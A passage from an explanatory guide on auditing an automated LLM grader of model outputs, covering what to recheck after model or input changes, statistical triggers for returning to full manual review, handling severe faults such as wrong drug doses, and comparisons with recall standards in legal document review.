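| New model producing the outputs | Criteria and planted errors | Fresh labels for flagged and passed outputs, with a larger first audit |
| New kinds of input | Results for the old kinds | Separate sample of the new kind, or all of it if there are few |
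| New definition of a fault | Stored outputs, but not their labels | Relabeling |

Running a new grader on stored outputs takes almost no human time, so the team can do it whenever a vendor updates the model. This check would have revealed the drop in catch rate that Cao and colleagues saw with later versions of GPT-4.

### When to return to full manual review

The team should decide in advance which results will make it stop relying on the grader, because a bad audit is easy to explain away when the alternative is 200 hours of reading. The example team could set the trigger at six or more false passes in an audit of 300. If the grader still catches 85% of faults, the audit will reach six by chance in about one release in 30. If the catch rate has fallen to 60%, it will reach six about 70% of the time. With a trigger of five, the team would detect the drop about 84% of the time, but would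 also return to full reading unnecessarily in about one release in ten.

A single severe fault should be enough to trigger more manual review. If the audit finds one wrong drug dose in 300 outputs, the whole batch could plausibly contain as many as 27, so the team should read every output that mentions a dose before release. It can keep using the grader for other outputs if nothing suggests that they have the same problem.

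Full review is also the safe choice after an untested change. If two careful readers often disagree about audited outputs, the team should return to full review until it clarifies the criteria.

The decision should depend on the kind of errors missed as well as their number. Under both antitrust orders, recall of around 70% to 80% is consistent with an adequate review, but the final decision also depends on what the review missed. If it missed many important, non-duplicate documents, the company has to continue the review and repeat the validation. Similarly, ten false passes with the same harmless formatting error are less worrying than two with different factual errors.

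If the grader keeps running in the background during the extra reading, the example team can use the human labels to fix and retest it before returning to automated grading. Reading one whole release would give the team about 100 faulty outputs with human labels.

Manual review needs an audit too. The order in the chicken case applied whether a company used software or had people read every document. A company that relied on people alone had to sample 2,500 of the documents its reviewers had rejected. A company using software had to sample the same number from its two discarded groups combined.
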